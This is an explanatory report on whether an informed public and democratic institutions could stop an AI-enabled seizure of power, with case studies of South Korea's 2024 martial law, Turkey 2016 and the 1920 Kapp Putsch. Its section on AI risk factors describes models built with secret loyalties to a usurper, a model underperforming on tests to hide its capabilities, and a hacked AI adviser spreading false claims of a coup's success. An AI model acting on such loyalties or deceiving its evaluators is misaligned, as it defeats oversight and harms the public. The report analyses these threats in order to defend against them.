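# Whether public awareness and democratic checks would stop an AI-enabled seizure of power

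## The argument that an informed public would stop a takeover

In an AI-enabled seizure of power, one person or a small group uses AI systems to gain illegitimate control of a state through force, legal means or stealth. Researchers who study the risk worry most about heads of state, military officials, and executives of the companies that build the most capable AI. Because the debate is about a forecast, much of the evidence has to come from earlier power grabs that did not involve AI.

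Many people respond to the forecast by saying that democracies already have defences. Voters can remove a leader, judges can rule against him, journalists can expose him and soldiers can refuse his orders. On this view, an attempt would become known, and enough people would then act together to stop it.

### Why almost everyone would want to stop it

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, sets out the case for optimism in *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. She first points out that power is widely shared today. More than two billion people live in electoral democracies, no country earns more than a quarter of world income, and no company earns as much as 1 per cent of it. Anyone who wanted to rule alone would have to take power from those who hold it now, who in a democracy include the electorate, civil society and the media. Hadshar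 expects them to fight hard to keep it.

She lists other obstacles. There may be a low limit on how good AI can get at the skills that matter, such as persuasion or AI research, in which case no developer would gain a lasting lead over its rivals. Ordinary regulation may be enough to prevent a takeover. A plotter might also hesitate to rely on AI if he feared that it was misaligned, meaning that it did not reliably pursue the goals its makers intended, and might act against him.

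Zershaaneh Qureshi made a stronger version of this argument when she interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours in 2026. She said most of today's elites would lose from a takeover along with the general public, because they would end up beneath the new rulers. People at AI companies that were behind, or unsure of finishing first, would have reason to resist the leading company, and old institutions exist to prevent such an outcome. She asked why the majority would not win if almost nobody wanted a takeover. She argued that this opposition would have political force, since politicians need votes at the next election and she expects many voters to distrust AI companies. The rich fund campaigns and would still have influence during the early stages. She also found it hard to believe that people would quietly give up political rights that earlier generations had spent decades winning.

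The historical record supports this argument to some extent. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that the danger is serious, but they accept that mature democracies rarely experience military coups or even attempts at them. They also see a reason for powerful people to cooperate in advance to prevent a takeover. A minister or chief executive who does not know which rival might one day be able to seize control has an interest in making sure that nobody can.

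Anyone who predicts a lasting takeover therefore has to explain how all this resistance would fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and that an account of the danger has to explain why the available means of correction would not work.

### Speed and confusion

Hadshar grants that hardly anyone wants a takeover, but doubts that people would manage to coordinate against one. Existing checks and balances developed over centuries among people working at human speed and with human abilities, and she sees no guarantee that they would hold once a few actors could use vast amounts of AI labour in politics.

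She gives two main reasons. The first is that change may come too fast, especially if AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones, a feedback loop that researchers call an intelligence explosion. The second is that people may be confused by what Hadshar calls epistemic interference, meaning anything, deliberate or not, that weakens their ability to understand events and coordinate a response. Its causes could include the pace of events, unequal access to the AI tools that help people make sense of them, and powerful people hiding what they are doing.

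Hadshar replied to Qureshi that voters and wealthy elites may both be distracted. A war, mass unemployment or a dispute over the rights of AI systems could easily draw attention away from a constitutional question, and voters who had lost their jobs might press for larger state payments and neglect political safeguards. Outsiders may not know who has the best models or what private deals the largest players have made, which makes it hard to tell ordinary collusion from a permanent loss of power. Some of the people able to resist might also accept money not to. She pointed out that companies and governments already race for the lead in AI, although it is far from clear that racing is in their interest.

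Some parts of this reply are better supported than others. Distracted voters and divided elites are familiar from ordinary politics, without any new technology. The claim that AI will develop too fast for institutions to respond depends on a forecast of its pace. Hadshar would expect human institutions to respond in time at business-as-usual speeds, though she finds such speeds implausible. She also concedes that people would fight if the danger were plain and nothing more urgent competed with it. She likewise predicts in her article that the electorate, civil society and the media will defend their power "if they are able to tell what's going on".

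Some danger would remain even if progress were slower. A head of state could have military AI systems trained to obey him personally even if many equally capable companies supplied them. Hadshar attributes the failure in that scenario to weakened government and to companies that do not jointly refuse. She suspects that confusion matters more in a slow-moving world, because turning control over information into power takes time.

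### Six steps from discovery to defeat

The argument that people would notice a takeover and stop it contains several claims. This report divides it into six steps, a division none of the works cited here uses.

1. Detection: someone outside the group behind the attempt finds out what the group is doing.
2. Recognition: people understand that what they see is a power grab, and do not take it for routine politics, an emergency measure or a technical change.
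3. Common knowledge: everyone who matters knows the fact, knows that the others know it, and so on, so that each can count on the others.
4. Willingness: enough of them are prepared to bear the cost of acting.
5. Leverage: they can withhold or impose something that the usurper needs or fears, such as votes, labour, obedience, money or force.
6. Time: they act before the change becomes irreversible.

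An invented example shows how a takeover can succeed when just one of these conditions is missing. The interior minister of a small republic has a contractor alter the AI system that relays orders to the national police, so that his instructions outrank those of the courts. A technician finds the change and tells a newspaper, and readers understand that the minister means to ignore the courts over the coming election. Most police commanders would refuse to serve him if they could refuse together, they still control their officers, and the election is six weeks away. But the minister's staff send each commander forged messages in which all the others pledge their support. Nobody wants to be the only one to refuse, so they all obey. The conditions of detection, recognition, willingness, leverage and time are all met, but the takeover succeeds because the commanders lack common knowledge of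 their willingness to refuse. If they met and discovered the forgery in the seventh week, after the minister had replaced them, they would be too late to stop him.

Past coups make the forged messages more plausible. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that some coups succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening, and that plotters often discourage opposition by making success look inevitable. They argue that expectations work against plotters in mature democracies, where coups are rare because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

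A defence that requires several steps can be fragile even when each step is likely to hold. If each of the six steps had a 90 per cent chance of holding, independently of the rest, all six would hold about 53 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent each, the figure falls to 26 per cent. These figures are illustrative and probably understate the defenders' chances. The steps are not independent, since a free press helps with detection, recognition and common knowledge, and the defence can succeed by more than one route, since a court may succeed where a strike fails. A plotter also has several steps to complete. He has to recruit helpers, keep them quiet and get them to obey. Much of the worry about AI is that it might reduce the number of steps he must complete without reducing the number the defenders must.

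Two of the six steps depend on conditions that AI might change permanently. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs, includes in its definition the requirement that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse the new order. It lists human redundancy among the ways this could happen. People have kept a stake in political order because rulers needed their labour, purchases, military service and cooperation in government, and automation could weaken each of those needs. If people lost this leverage, having more time to organise would not help them, because they would have nothing left to withhold.

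### Coup, self-coup and backsliding

Which step is most likely to fail depends on the kind of power grab. A coup is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other insiders to take over the executive, usually within hours or days, as the Chilean army did under Augusto Pinochet in 1973. In a self-coup, a leader already in office tries to take powers that the constitution denies him, for instance by closing the legislature. In Asia Times in December 2024, the political scientists John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright, who compile a dataset of coups, gave the recent example of President Kais Saied of Tunisia, who dismissed parliament in July 2021 and was still in power more than three years later.

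Chin and Wright count an event as either kind of coup only if it involves a concrete, observable and illegal action. They include Donald Trump's pressure on local officials and on his vice-president, Mike Pence, to overturn the result of the 2020 US election. They exclude the extension of term limits that Evo Morales obtained as president of Bolivia in 2017, which the courts approved. They think such a change may damage democracy, but the procedure was constitutional.

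Cases like the Bolivian one come closer to backsliding, in which an elected government gradually weakens elections, courts, the press and other checks, often through formally legal steps. *On Democratic Backsliding*, by the political scientist Nancy Bermeo, defines the word more broadly as any state-led weakening or elimination of the institutions that sustain a democracy, which includes coups. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, Davidson uses "executive coup" for a process in which a head of state fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists until no check remains. Most of that process is backsliding in the narrower sense used here, and only an illegal final act would make it a self-coup.

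A coup is usually easy to detect once it starts, but its opponents have little time, and each has to guess what everyone else will do. The leader of a self-coup also benefits from holding an office that people are used to obeying. Chin and Wright report that about half of traditional coup attempts succeed, compared with more than four in five self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders. When self-coups fail, it is usually because military and party elites desert the leader, sometimes after large crowds have made the officers nervous. The outcome in these cases depends on whether opponents are willing to resist and have the leverage to succeed, and public awareness matters most when it influences the armed forces or members of parliament.

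Backsliding gives its opponents far more time, often years, but it is harder to recognise. Haggard (2021) examines sixteen cases in Latin America, Eastern Europe, Africa and the United States in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, and concludes that gradual abuses divide and disorient the opposition. He also points to polarisation and to rulers' control of the legislature, which affect people's willingness to act and the strength of institutional checks (the bodies that can block, reverse or punish the executive, such as courts, election authorities, auditors and regional governments). JongWon Lee similarly observes in *Not Too Unrealistic a Future of Liberal Democracy* that recent democratic crises tend to be slow and hard to detect, and that the open declaration of martial law in South Korea in 2024 was an exception.

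Scholars do not entirely agree on the trend. Bermeo found that open-ended coups, executive coups and blatant election-day fraud had declined since the Cold War, while subtler methods had increased. Chin and Wright count more self-coups in the decade before December 2024 than in any other ten-year period since the Second World War. The difference may be partly because Bermeo was writing in 2016. She also judged the newer mix of methods easier to reverse than the old one, and the dictatorships that followed shorter-lived and less authoritarian, which favours the optimists.

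### Three ways in which AI could weaken resistance

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three risk factors that advanced AI would add to the older methods. They stress that all three assume AI far beyond what existed when they published in April 2025, meaning systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. The first two factors also require governments and armed forces to deploy such systems in important roles. They acknowledge broad disagreement about whether and when this will happen, and because it had not yet happened, they support their case with reasoning and scenarios.

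An AI system has singular loyalty when its builders openly design it to put one leader's orders above the law or the institution. In one scenario, a popular president places AI systems throughout the executive branch and demands that they prioritise his directives. The media protest and officials resign, but the courts let the programme go ahead. Detection is easy because the president acts openly. Recognition may be harder, because a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and can present a demand for obedience as proper. Willingness and leverage suffer more, because the people who might have refused an illegal order no longer hold the posts in which refusal would matter. This change goes well beyond anything in the historical cases.

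The public may not learn of a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition that makes an AI system serve one person or group while it appears to serve its users. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a chief executive might order the AI systems that do his company's research to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass it on to their successors, until systems with the same hidden allegiance ran military equipment. If nobody finds the loyalty, the public cannot respond to it, and by the time it becomes apparent it may be too late to act. The paper does not claim that this was possible in 2025. According to the paper, the deceptive behaviour that developers could then train into a model was basic and easy to discover, and a secret loyalty would be very hard to build into a prominent system unnoticed. It predicts that concealment will become more sophisticated but that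 detection methods will improve too, so the outcome depends on which is ahead and on how much access auditors get.

Exclusive access, the remaining factor, means that only a few people can use the most capable AI systems. It affects time most directly, because a single leading project might, according to the paper, put more intellectual labour into military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. It also makes detection harder, because a group that designs and builds weapons without human workers has no workers who might report it. Exclusive access could also damage common knowledge. In another of the scenarios, a few officers hack the AI adviser that most of the military relies on, and it tells everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Superior persuasion could affect recognition and willingness, if AI proves as persuasive as some experiments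 suggest.

The factors also reinforce one another. A company head with exclusive access to the best research systems could use them to plant secret loyalties that outsiders lack the tools to find, and a model with a secret loyalty could underperform on tests to hide its capabilities from everyone else. The paper treats the outcome as open. It recommends audits, wider sharing of AI capabilities and several independent suppliers for military systems, and argues that many potential usurpers would probably be opportunists who would never try without an easy opening.

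### What five cases can and cannot measure

The historical evidence comes from five countries: South Korea, where a self-coup failed in 2024; Germany, where a coup collapsed in 1920 and a takeover succeeded in 1933; Peru, where the president carried out a self-coup in 1992 but later fell from power; Hungary, where democracy has been backsliding since 2010; and Venezuela, where the 2024 election was stolen. The cases were deliberately chosen to cover different methods and outcomes, and resistance held or gave way at different steps. They are useful for studying how a defence works but can't be used to estimate how often one works, because their outcomes were known beforehand and a different choice of countries would have changed the success rate.

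Calculating a success rate for coups requires a full list of attempts, and the rate depends on what the list includes. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a global registry, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that never reached an attempt between 1945 and early 2026. The success rate is 54 per cent of attempts, or 41 per cent if conspiracies are included. Conspiracies are the most relevant group for studying detection, but their count is also the most likely to be incomplete, since a plot that its members abandoned before anyone found out leaves little trace.

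The success rate for self-coups, more than four in five, has a different weakness. Chin and Wright recorded 46 self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945, and they say that a leader who attempts one presumably expects to succeed. The rate therefore leaves out leaders who considered how courts, colleagues and crowds would probably respond and decided against trying. Public awareness and democratic checks may have had their greatest effect in those cases.

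## South Korea, 2024: martial law reversed in six hours

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on live television and sent troops and police to the National Assembly, the country's single-chamber parliament. He withdrew the declaration about six hours later. Of the five cases, this self-coup most strongly supports the view that an alert public can stop a takeover.

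The opposition Democratic Party controlled the Assembly. It had proposed 22 impeachment motions against officials since Yoon took office and was trying to cut his 2025 budget. Yoon also suspected fraud in the April 2024 parliamentary election, which his People Power Party had lost.

### Months of warning

Yoon had talked about martial law for most of a year before he declared it. Yeo In-hyung, then head of military counterintelligence, described the preparations to prosecutors. At a dinner in March 2024, Yoon reportedly said he meant to declare martial law soon, and his defence minister, Shin Won-sik, and his intelligence director both objected. Shin then phoned Yeo and the head of presidential security, Kim Yong-hyun, to discuss how to block the idea. Yoon moved Shin to another post and made Kim defence minister in September. Kim and Yeo both later helped carry out martial law.

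Some opposition politicians suspected that martial law was coming. Kim Min-seok, a senior Democrat, said publicly that he had good reason to believe the government was planning it, and the president's office called the claim groundless. When members of parliament asked Kim Yong-hyun about it at his confirmation hearing, he said such talk was out of date and asked, "Do you think the military would even follow the order?"

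Early detection therefore achieved little. The ministers who objected did so in private, and the politicians who warned the public could not prove their claims. Kim's reply also shows how confidence in a democracy's defences can weaken them, since he used the common belief that soldiers would refuse orders to argue that nobody needed to prepare.

### From the broadcast to the vote

Shortly before the broadcast, Yoon called eleven members of his cabinet to his office for a meeting that lasted about five minutes. Several later testified that he told them his decision without asking for their views, according to KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*. Yoon began speaking on television at 10.23 p.m. and declared martial law at 10.27, accusing the opposition of sympathy with North Korea. At 10.28 Kim told Yeo to arrest the politicians on a list. Two minutes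 later Kim told senior commanders by video link that he would punish anyone who disobeyed.

The decree took effect at 11 p.m. It banned the activities of the National Assembly, regional assemblies and political parties, placed the media under military control and allowed arrests without a warrant. But under the constitution, a president must lift martial law when a majority of the Assembly's members ask for it, as Reuters explained in *South Korea's short-lived martial law*. The Assembly has 300 seats, so Yoon's opponents needed 151 votes and somewhere to hold the vote.

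Legislators started for the parliament building at once. Dawn reported that by 10.40 p.m. the Democratic leader, Lee Jae-myung, was livestreaming from his car on the way there. *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance* (Rising and Kim, 2024) reports that he warned viewers that soldiers might arrest legislators and asked the public to come and help them get inside. The stream ran for nearly 23 minutes, and towards the end Lee climbed over a fence into the grounds. Han Dong-hoon, who led Yoon's own party, called on the Assembly to annul the decree, according to Thai PBS World's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul*.

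Crowds were gathering outside the gates of parliament. Protesters surrounded an armoured vehicle and held it up until police cleared a path. By about midnight more than 150 legislators had reached parliament, but many had arrived after the police and soldiers and struggled to get to the main chamber. The speaker, Woo Won-shik, 67, climbed a fence. Helicopters brought in special forces, who smashed windows to enter the main building, while parliamentary staff blocked the way with office furniture. Ahn Gwi-ryeong, a spokesperson for the Democratic Party, grabbed the barrel of a soldier's rifle and shouted that he should be ashamed.

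Woo had started the session by 12.48 a.m. At 12.50 Yoon and Kim ordered two commanders to break into the chamber and remove the legislators. At 1.02 the members present voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, and the troops began to leave within ten minutes. Yoon did not announce that he accepted the vote until 4.26, and his cabinet formally lifted martial law at 4.30.

### What the soldiers and police did with their orders

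The fullest early account of the orders is the Constitutional Court's April 2025 verdict, translated in *SPECIAL NOTE: The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*. The court found that Yoon told the commander of the army's special forces and others to "break down the doors, go in and drag out all the people in there". He phoned the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, six times, and Cho ordered a complete blockade of parliament, which kept some members out. Kim told Yeo to locate 14 people, including the speaker and party leaders, in case he wanted them arrested. Other soldiers entered the National Election Commission without a warrant, took the phones of staff on duty and filmed its computer systems.

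According to a defence ministry report that an opposition member obtained, the operation involved about 1,580 troops, 12 helicopters and more than 9,000 rounds of live ammunition. That was enough force to storm the parliament building, which was barricaded with office furniture. The justices attributed the speed of the vote to citizens' resistance and to "the passive performance of duties by the military and police".

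Testimony includes examples of that passivity. Hong Jang-won, deputy director of the National Intelligence Service, said that Yoon called him at 10.53 p.m. and told him to help counterintelligence arrest political opponents. Hong said that he refused, and Yoon later dismissed him. Cho testified that he ignored a request to track politicians so that soldiers could arrest them. Counterintelligence troops sent to an election commission training centre questioned their orders and delayed their arrival by driving slowly or stopping at rest areas. An opposition member reported that some soldiers judged their orders illegal and stalled by eating noodles at a convenience store. He also reported that after a major questioned the deployment, a brigadier general assaulted him and forced him onto a bus.

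These accounts describe individual acts and do not show how many people refused. Some come from people with a strong interest in appearing reluctant. Cho may have ignored the request to track politicians, but he did order the blockade. Many soldiers had little idea of what they were being asked to do. Special forces units had heard that afternoon only that the situation with North Korea was serious, so their later slowness may reflect confusion as well as principle. The motives are less clear than the general pattern, which is that several men at the top of the army and police cooperated and much of the delay came from people below them.

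Yoon maintains that he never meant to seize power. He told the court that he had declared martial law to warn the public about the opposition's conduct and was ready to respect a vote against it. If that were true, the episode would be weak evidence of how well a democracy can resist a determined attempt. The Constitutional Court rejected his account because he had used soldiers and police to obstruct the vote. The judge at his criminal trial went further and found that Yoon had tried to seize the Assembly and establish unchecked power for an indefinite period, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former South Korean president receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026).

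### Removal from office and the trials

The vote ended martial law but left Yoon in office. The Assembly tried to impeach him on 7 December, but most of his party stayed away. The attempt failed because impeachment needed 200 votes and 195 members took part. A week later, 204 members voted to impeach him, which required support from his own party. His powers then passed to the prime minister.

Removal then depended on the Constitutional Court. Eight of its nine seats were filled and removal required six votes, so three dissents would have returned Yoon to power. Two of the eight justices were due to retire on 18 April 2025. The judge Eungi Hong, in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* (2025), points out that the court had to rule while it still had a quorum. On 4 April, 111 days after the case began, all eight justices voted to remove him. They upheld all five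 grounds for impeachment, according to KBS World's *'Grave Breach of Constitutional Order'*.

Some armed officials continued to obey Yoon even after his impeachment. In January 2025 he used the Presidential Security Service to obstruct investigators who had come to detain him. He received a seven-year prison sentence for that obstruction, his treatment of the cabinet, and a martial law document that aides drew up after the event. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence in July 2026, in the first of the martial law cases to reach it (ABC News, *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026).

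In the main case, a Seoul court convicted Yoon on 19 February 2026 of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison. He has appealed, and prosecutors have asked for the death penalty. The appeal verdict is due on 26 January 2027 (Hwang, *Two years after martial law*, 2026). Another case concerns drones that Yoon sent over Pyongyang around October 2024. Prosecutors said he was trying to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. On 4 December 2026, an appeal court cut his sentence in that case from 30 to 23 years (Xinhua, *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years*, 2026).

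Prosecutors have charged many others. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Two years after martial law, 75 have been indicted* reports that 56 people face insurrection charges. At first trial, Kim Yong-hyun received 30 years in prison, Cho 12 years, and five senior military commanders between nine and 18 years. Lower-ranking defendants have often done better, and trial courts have acquitted 15 of those charged with insurrection. Hong Jang-won, whose account of refusing Yoon's order became well known, is now on trial too, after a special counsel indicted him in August 2026 on a charge of performing key duties in the insurrection.

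In November 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the declaration was plainly unconstitutional, but it also narrowed the crime of insurrection. Prosecutors must now show that a defendant intended to undermine the constitutional order or was willing to accept that outcome. The court sent back the case of Han Duck-soo, the prime minister at the time, for another hearing because prosecutors had not proved that he meant to help Yoon when he proposed a cabinet meeting. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case* reports that the majority thought the meeting could not have restrained Yoon anyway. The constitution requires the cabinet to deliberate before a president declares martial law, but that night this check was only a formality.

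The judgments will influence what officials expect if another president tries the same thing. The long sentences for commanders make it look dangerous to obey an illegal order, but the narrower definition of the crime may reassure officials who would go along with one without wanting it to succeed.

### Why a coup turns on expectations

The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who interviewed participants in Ghana's coups, has a theory that helps explain how so large an operation could collapse in minutes. In *Seizing Power* (2014), he argues that a coup is a coordination game, rather than a battle that the stronger force wins or an election in which soldiers back the side they prefer. Most officers want above all to be on the same side as other officers, because a divided army may end up fighting itself. Each officer therefore acts on a guess about what the others will do. Plotters try to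 make their victory look certain, which is why so many of them seize a broadcasting station early.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose an officer assigns a value of 3 to everyone refusing the plotters, 2 to everyone obeying, and 0 to a split. If he thinks the others will refuse with probability *p*, refusing is worth 3*p* to him and obeying is worth 2(1 − *p*). He refuses only if 3*p* is greater than 2(1 − *p*), or *p* is above 0.4. So although he would rather see the coup fail, he will help it succeed if he thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that his colleagues will refuse. A plotter can therefore win him over by convincing him that his colleagues will probably obey, without changing his opinion of the coup.

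Yoon began with great advantages. He could address the whole country at once, and his defence minister could order and threaten every senior commander through the normal chain of command. But Yoon did not control what people saw next, and anyone with a phone could watch legislators climbing into parliament. He ordered his interior minister to cut power and water to news outlets critical of him. The military announced media controls at 11.28 p.m. but took no immediate steps to enforce them.

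In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much can depend on what people see others do. Each person in his model has a threshold, the number of others who must already be acting before that person joins. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 acts first and the person with threshold 1 joins. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are acting.

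Without the person with threshold 1, the person with threshold 0 still acts, but everyone else needs to see at least two people acting, so nobody follows. The crowd is one person instead of 100, although the 99 remaining people are the same. If *F*(*n*) is the number of people with a threshold of *n* or less, a crowd of *n* grows as long as *F*(*n*) is larger than *n*. *F*(1) is 2 in the full group, so the crowd keeps growing, but it is only 1 without the missing person, so the crowd stops. An opinion poll would have found almost no difference between the two groups, which is a reason to be careful about predicting resistance from how many people say they oppose a takeover.

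A broadcast can fill such a gap. If the 99 people also see a stranger acting on a livestream, they count two people acting, so the person with threshold 2 joins and the rest follow one by one. Lee's livestream may have had this effect in Seoul. Viewers saw a prominent politician taking a personal risk and learned where to go and what the legislators needed. A person deciding whether to leave home at 11 p.m. could also see that others were already there.

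The vote also mattered because it gave soldiers reason to expect that other soldiers would stop. Before 1.02 a.m. an officer who doubted his orders had to decide alone whether they were illegal and whether his colleagues thought so too. Afterwards he knew that parliament had used the one power that obliged the president to lift martial law, and that every other officer could know this too. The unanimous result helped because Yoon could not point to any vote in his favour.

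The troops' withdrawal within minutes fits this explanation but does not prove it, because nobody measured anyone's threshold that night. Many soldiers were already reluctant, and Yoon announced his plan before his forces controlled the building, a basic mistake that a better organised plotter would have avoided by occupying the chamber first.

### How often coups and self-coups succeed

South Korea's outcome was unusual for an attempt of its kind. *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011), a widely used list, defines a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the sitting executive. It counts a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Of the 457 attempts it lists, 227 succeeded, just under half. The Cline Center's figure of 54 per cent is a little higher, partly because it covers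 different years and uses different definitions.

Yoon's attempt is better compared with the 46 self-coups by elected leaders since 1945 that Chin and Wright record than with Powell and Thyne's list, which excludes attempts by the sitting executive. More than four in five of those self-coups succeeded, including Alberto Fujimori's in Peru in 1992, so at most nine failed. Someone who knew only that an elected president had sent soldiers against parliament should therefore have expected him to succeed.

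When a self-coup fails, it is usually because military and party elites desert the leader, according to Chin and Wright. In South Korea, only some of them did. The leader of Yoon's party opposed him within the hour, but most of its legislators protected him from the first impeachment attempt. Several of his top commanders obeyed him, at least until soldiers reached the National Assembly chamber. Stopping Yoon did not require the whole elite to change sides, because a constitutional majority already opposed him and only had to get into the building.

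### Turkey, July 2016

Turkey's experience shows that the public can help to defeat a coup and still lose much of its democracy. On the evening of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish military blocked bridges in Istanbul, sent tanks into the streets and took over the state broadcaster, where soldiers made a presenter read out a statement that the armed forces had taken control. Seizing the broadcaster was the right move in Singh's terms, but the plotters left other channels on the air. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appeared on CNN Türk by video call, on a phone that a presenter held up to the camera, and told people to go out and resist. Mosques repeated the appeal over loudspeakers. Large crowds confronted the soldiers, and police and loyal army units retook their positions. By morning the coup had failed, and roughly 250 people who opposed it had been killed.

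All the main opposition parties in Turkey had condemned the 2016 coup attempt. After it failed, the government punished far more people than had taken part. It blamed followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen, who denied involvement. Within a day, the authorities had suspended more than 2,700 judges and prosecutors, too quickly to have examined each case. During a state of emergency that lasted two years, the government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees and closed well over a hundred media outlets. In April 2017, while the emergency was still in force, voters narrowly approved constitutional amendments that gave the president much greater power.

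The six steps held in Turkey as they did in South Korea. People saw the coup, understood it, found each other in the streets and acted in time. But defeating a coup can leave a country more exposed to backsliding. The Turkish crowds were protecting an elected president from soldiers, and he came out stronger and used the emergency to weaken the courts and the press, which might have restrained him later. In South Korea, parliament came out stronger after the crowds protected it from the president, and it went on to impeach him.

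### The people on whom the outcome depended

Yoon announced the decree on television, which a secret plotter would not do, so no one had to detect it. People recognized the danger quickly because South Koreans had lived under military rule until the 1980s, and because the leaders of both main parties called for an end to martial law that night. Livestreams and news cameras then made the danger common knowledge among the public, and the National Assembly's vote did the same among the soldiers.

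Ending martial law depended on particular people taking risks. Citizens slowed an armoured vehicle, parliamentary staff held the doors, and 190 legislators voted to lift martial law. The constitution required 151 votes, so the motion would have failed if the police had kept 40 of those legislators outside. The legislators had the legal power to end martial law, but they also depended on the soldiers and police holding back. Yoon ordered the chamber cleared twelve minutes before the vote, and the people who received that order, or would have had to carry it out, did not do so in time. Nobody could count on that delay if AI systems took their place.

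## Germany, 1920 and 1933: a general strike that worked and one that was never called

In Seoul, soldiers who deliberately moved slowly gave parliament time to vote, but in March 1920 the generals of Germany's first democracy, the Weimar Republic, declined to defend it against a coup. The government fled the capital, but a general strike and uncooperative officials defeated the plotters within five days. In 1933 Adolf Hitler became chancellor of the same republic and removed its legal checks in under two months, and the trade unions that had led the 1920 strike did not call another.

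### The army stands aside

The Kapp Putsch is named after Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official from East Prussia who declared himself chancellor, but a general, Walther von Lüttwitz, started it. The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to cut its army to 100,000 men and disband the Freikorps, volunteer units made up largely of former soldiers. On 29 February 1920 the defence minister, Gustav Noske, ordered a Freikorps brigade camped near Berlin to disband. Hermann Ehrhardt led its roughly 5,000 men. Lüttwitz, who commanded the regular troops around the capital, refused to lose the brigade. On 10 March he demanded that President Friedrich Ebert dissolve the National Assembly and put him in charge of the army. Ebert refused, and the next day Lüttwitz asked Ehrhardt how soon he could occupy Berlin.

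The government had some warning and issued arrest warrants for Kapp's circle before the coup, but sympathetic policemen warned the plotters, which gave them a reason to act at once. Noske also stationed two police regiments and an army regiment around the government buildings, but their commanders decided they would not obey an order to shoot.

Ehrhardt's men set off for the city on the night of 12 March, and Noske asked his senior generals to resist. In *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920* (1966), Brecht, an official in the chancellery, recalls that all but one of the generals advised against fighting, and that Hans von Seeckt explained, "The German army does not shoot at the German army". Singh's theory of coups puts this fear of a divided army at the centre of officers' decisions.

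The ministers left minutes before the brigade arrived, and on the morning of 13 March Kapp moved into the chancellery. The navy and the army commands in four eastern regions accepted him. Most other regional commanders sympathised but did not commit themselves. When the ministers reached Dresden, the local general would not back Ebert unconditionally, so they moved on to Stuttgart. On the way someone telegraphed ahead to suggest a military reception, but they cancelled the request after someone else asked whether the troops in Stuttgart might arrest them.

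### Twelve million strikers and a coat full of stamps

As the ministers left Berlin, the government's press chief handed Brecht a call for a general strike. The press chief had written the names of the Social Democratic ministers at the bottom himself. Brecht passed it to the newspapers. Most unions and the Independent Social Democrats, a party to the left of Ebert's, joined the call the same day. The Communists followed a day later.

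The strike began in Berlin on Sunday 14 March and spread across the country the next day. Riddell (2021), in *1920*, puts the number of strikers at 12 million, which other accounts give as an upper limit. The figure is so round that it is clearly an estimate, but even half of it would have been an enormous strike in a country of about 60 million people. German History in Documents and Images' *The Kapp-Lüttwitz Putsch in Berlin (1920)* describes factories, transport, power, shops and public administration at a complete standstill. Army units in Berlin had no newspapers or telephones to rely on, so they sent messages by courier. Kapp's side promised elections and then threatened strikers with death, but neither brought people back to work.

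Officials also refused to help the plotters. Brecht remembered that the first decrees after the revolution of 1918 had looked unconvincing without an official stamp, so before he left the chancellery he put all its metal stamps in his overcoat. A man with two soldiers carrying hand grenades then asked him to work for Chancellor Kapp. Brecht answered that he knew only Chancellor Gustav Bauer and had sworn an oath to the constitution. The Reichsbank, the central bank, refused to pay the plotters, according to German History in Documents and Images, and several well-known conservatives turned down posts in the new government.

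The strike needed millions of people, whereas a few officials could deny Kapp money and the appearance of lawful authority. But the civil service in the eastern provinces obeyed him, and many senior officials elsewhere waited to see who would win. Otto Meissner, who had just begun work in Ebert's office, drove to Stuttgart with letters of recommendation from both sides and showed whichever one suited the people who stopped his car.

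### Why the coup collapsed

Kapp gave up on 17 March. Lüttwitz tried to carry on as head of a military dictatorship, but his commanders deserted him and he resigned the next day.

Accounts differ on why the Kapp Putsch failed. Schneider (2021), in *Der Generalstreik gegen den Kapp-Lüttwitz-Putsch im März 1920*, holds that the unions saved democracy with the strike. Brecht gives equal weight to the workers' resistance, the loyalty of most top ministry officials and the shallowness of the venture. Spartacus Educational's *The Kapp Putsch* quotes Richard Watt, who blames Kapp's "total incompetence" as well as the strike, and Chris Harman, who thinks that workers in many places went beyond striking and so posed a greater threat to the plotters.

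These pressures all came within the same four days, so their effects can't be measured separately. The coup might have failed even without 12 million people on strike. About half of the coups since 1950 have failed, most of them without a strike of that size, and this one had obvious weaknesses. For example, Lüttwitz had brought Kapp's group into the plan only two days before the march. Still, the timing makes the strike and the officials' refusal the likelier explanation. No loyal army was advancing on Berlin, and the officers who accepted Kapp on 13 March abandoned Lüttwitz after several days in which the new government could hardly issue an order or pay a bill. The centre-right politicians who negotiated the plotters' exit also feared that a longer crisis would end in a communist revolution, which the strike had made more plausible.

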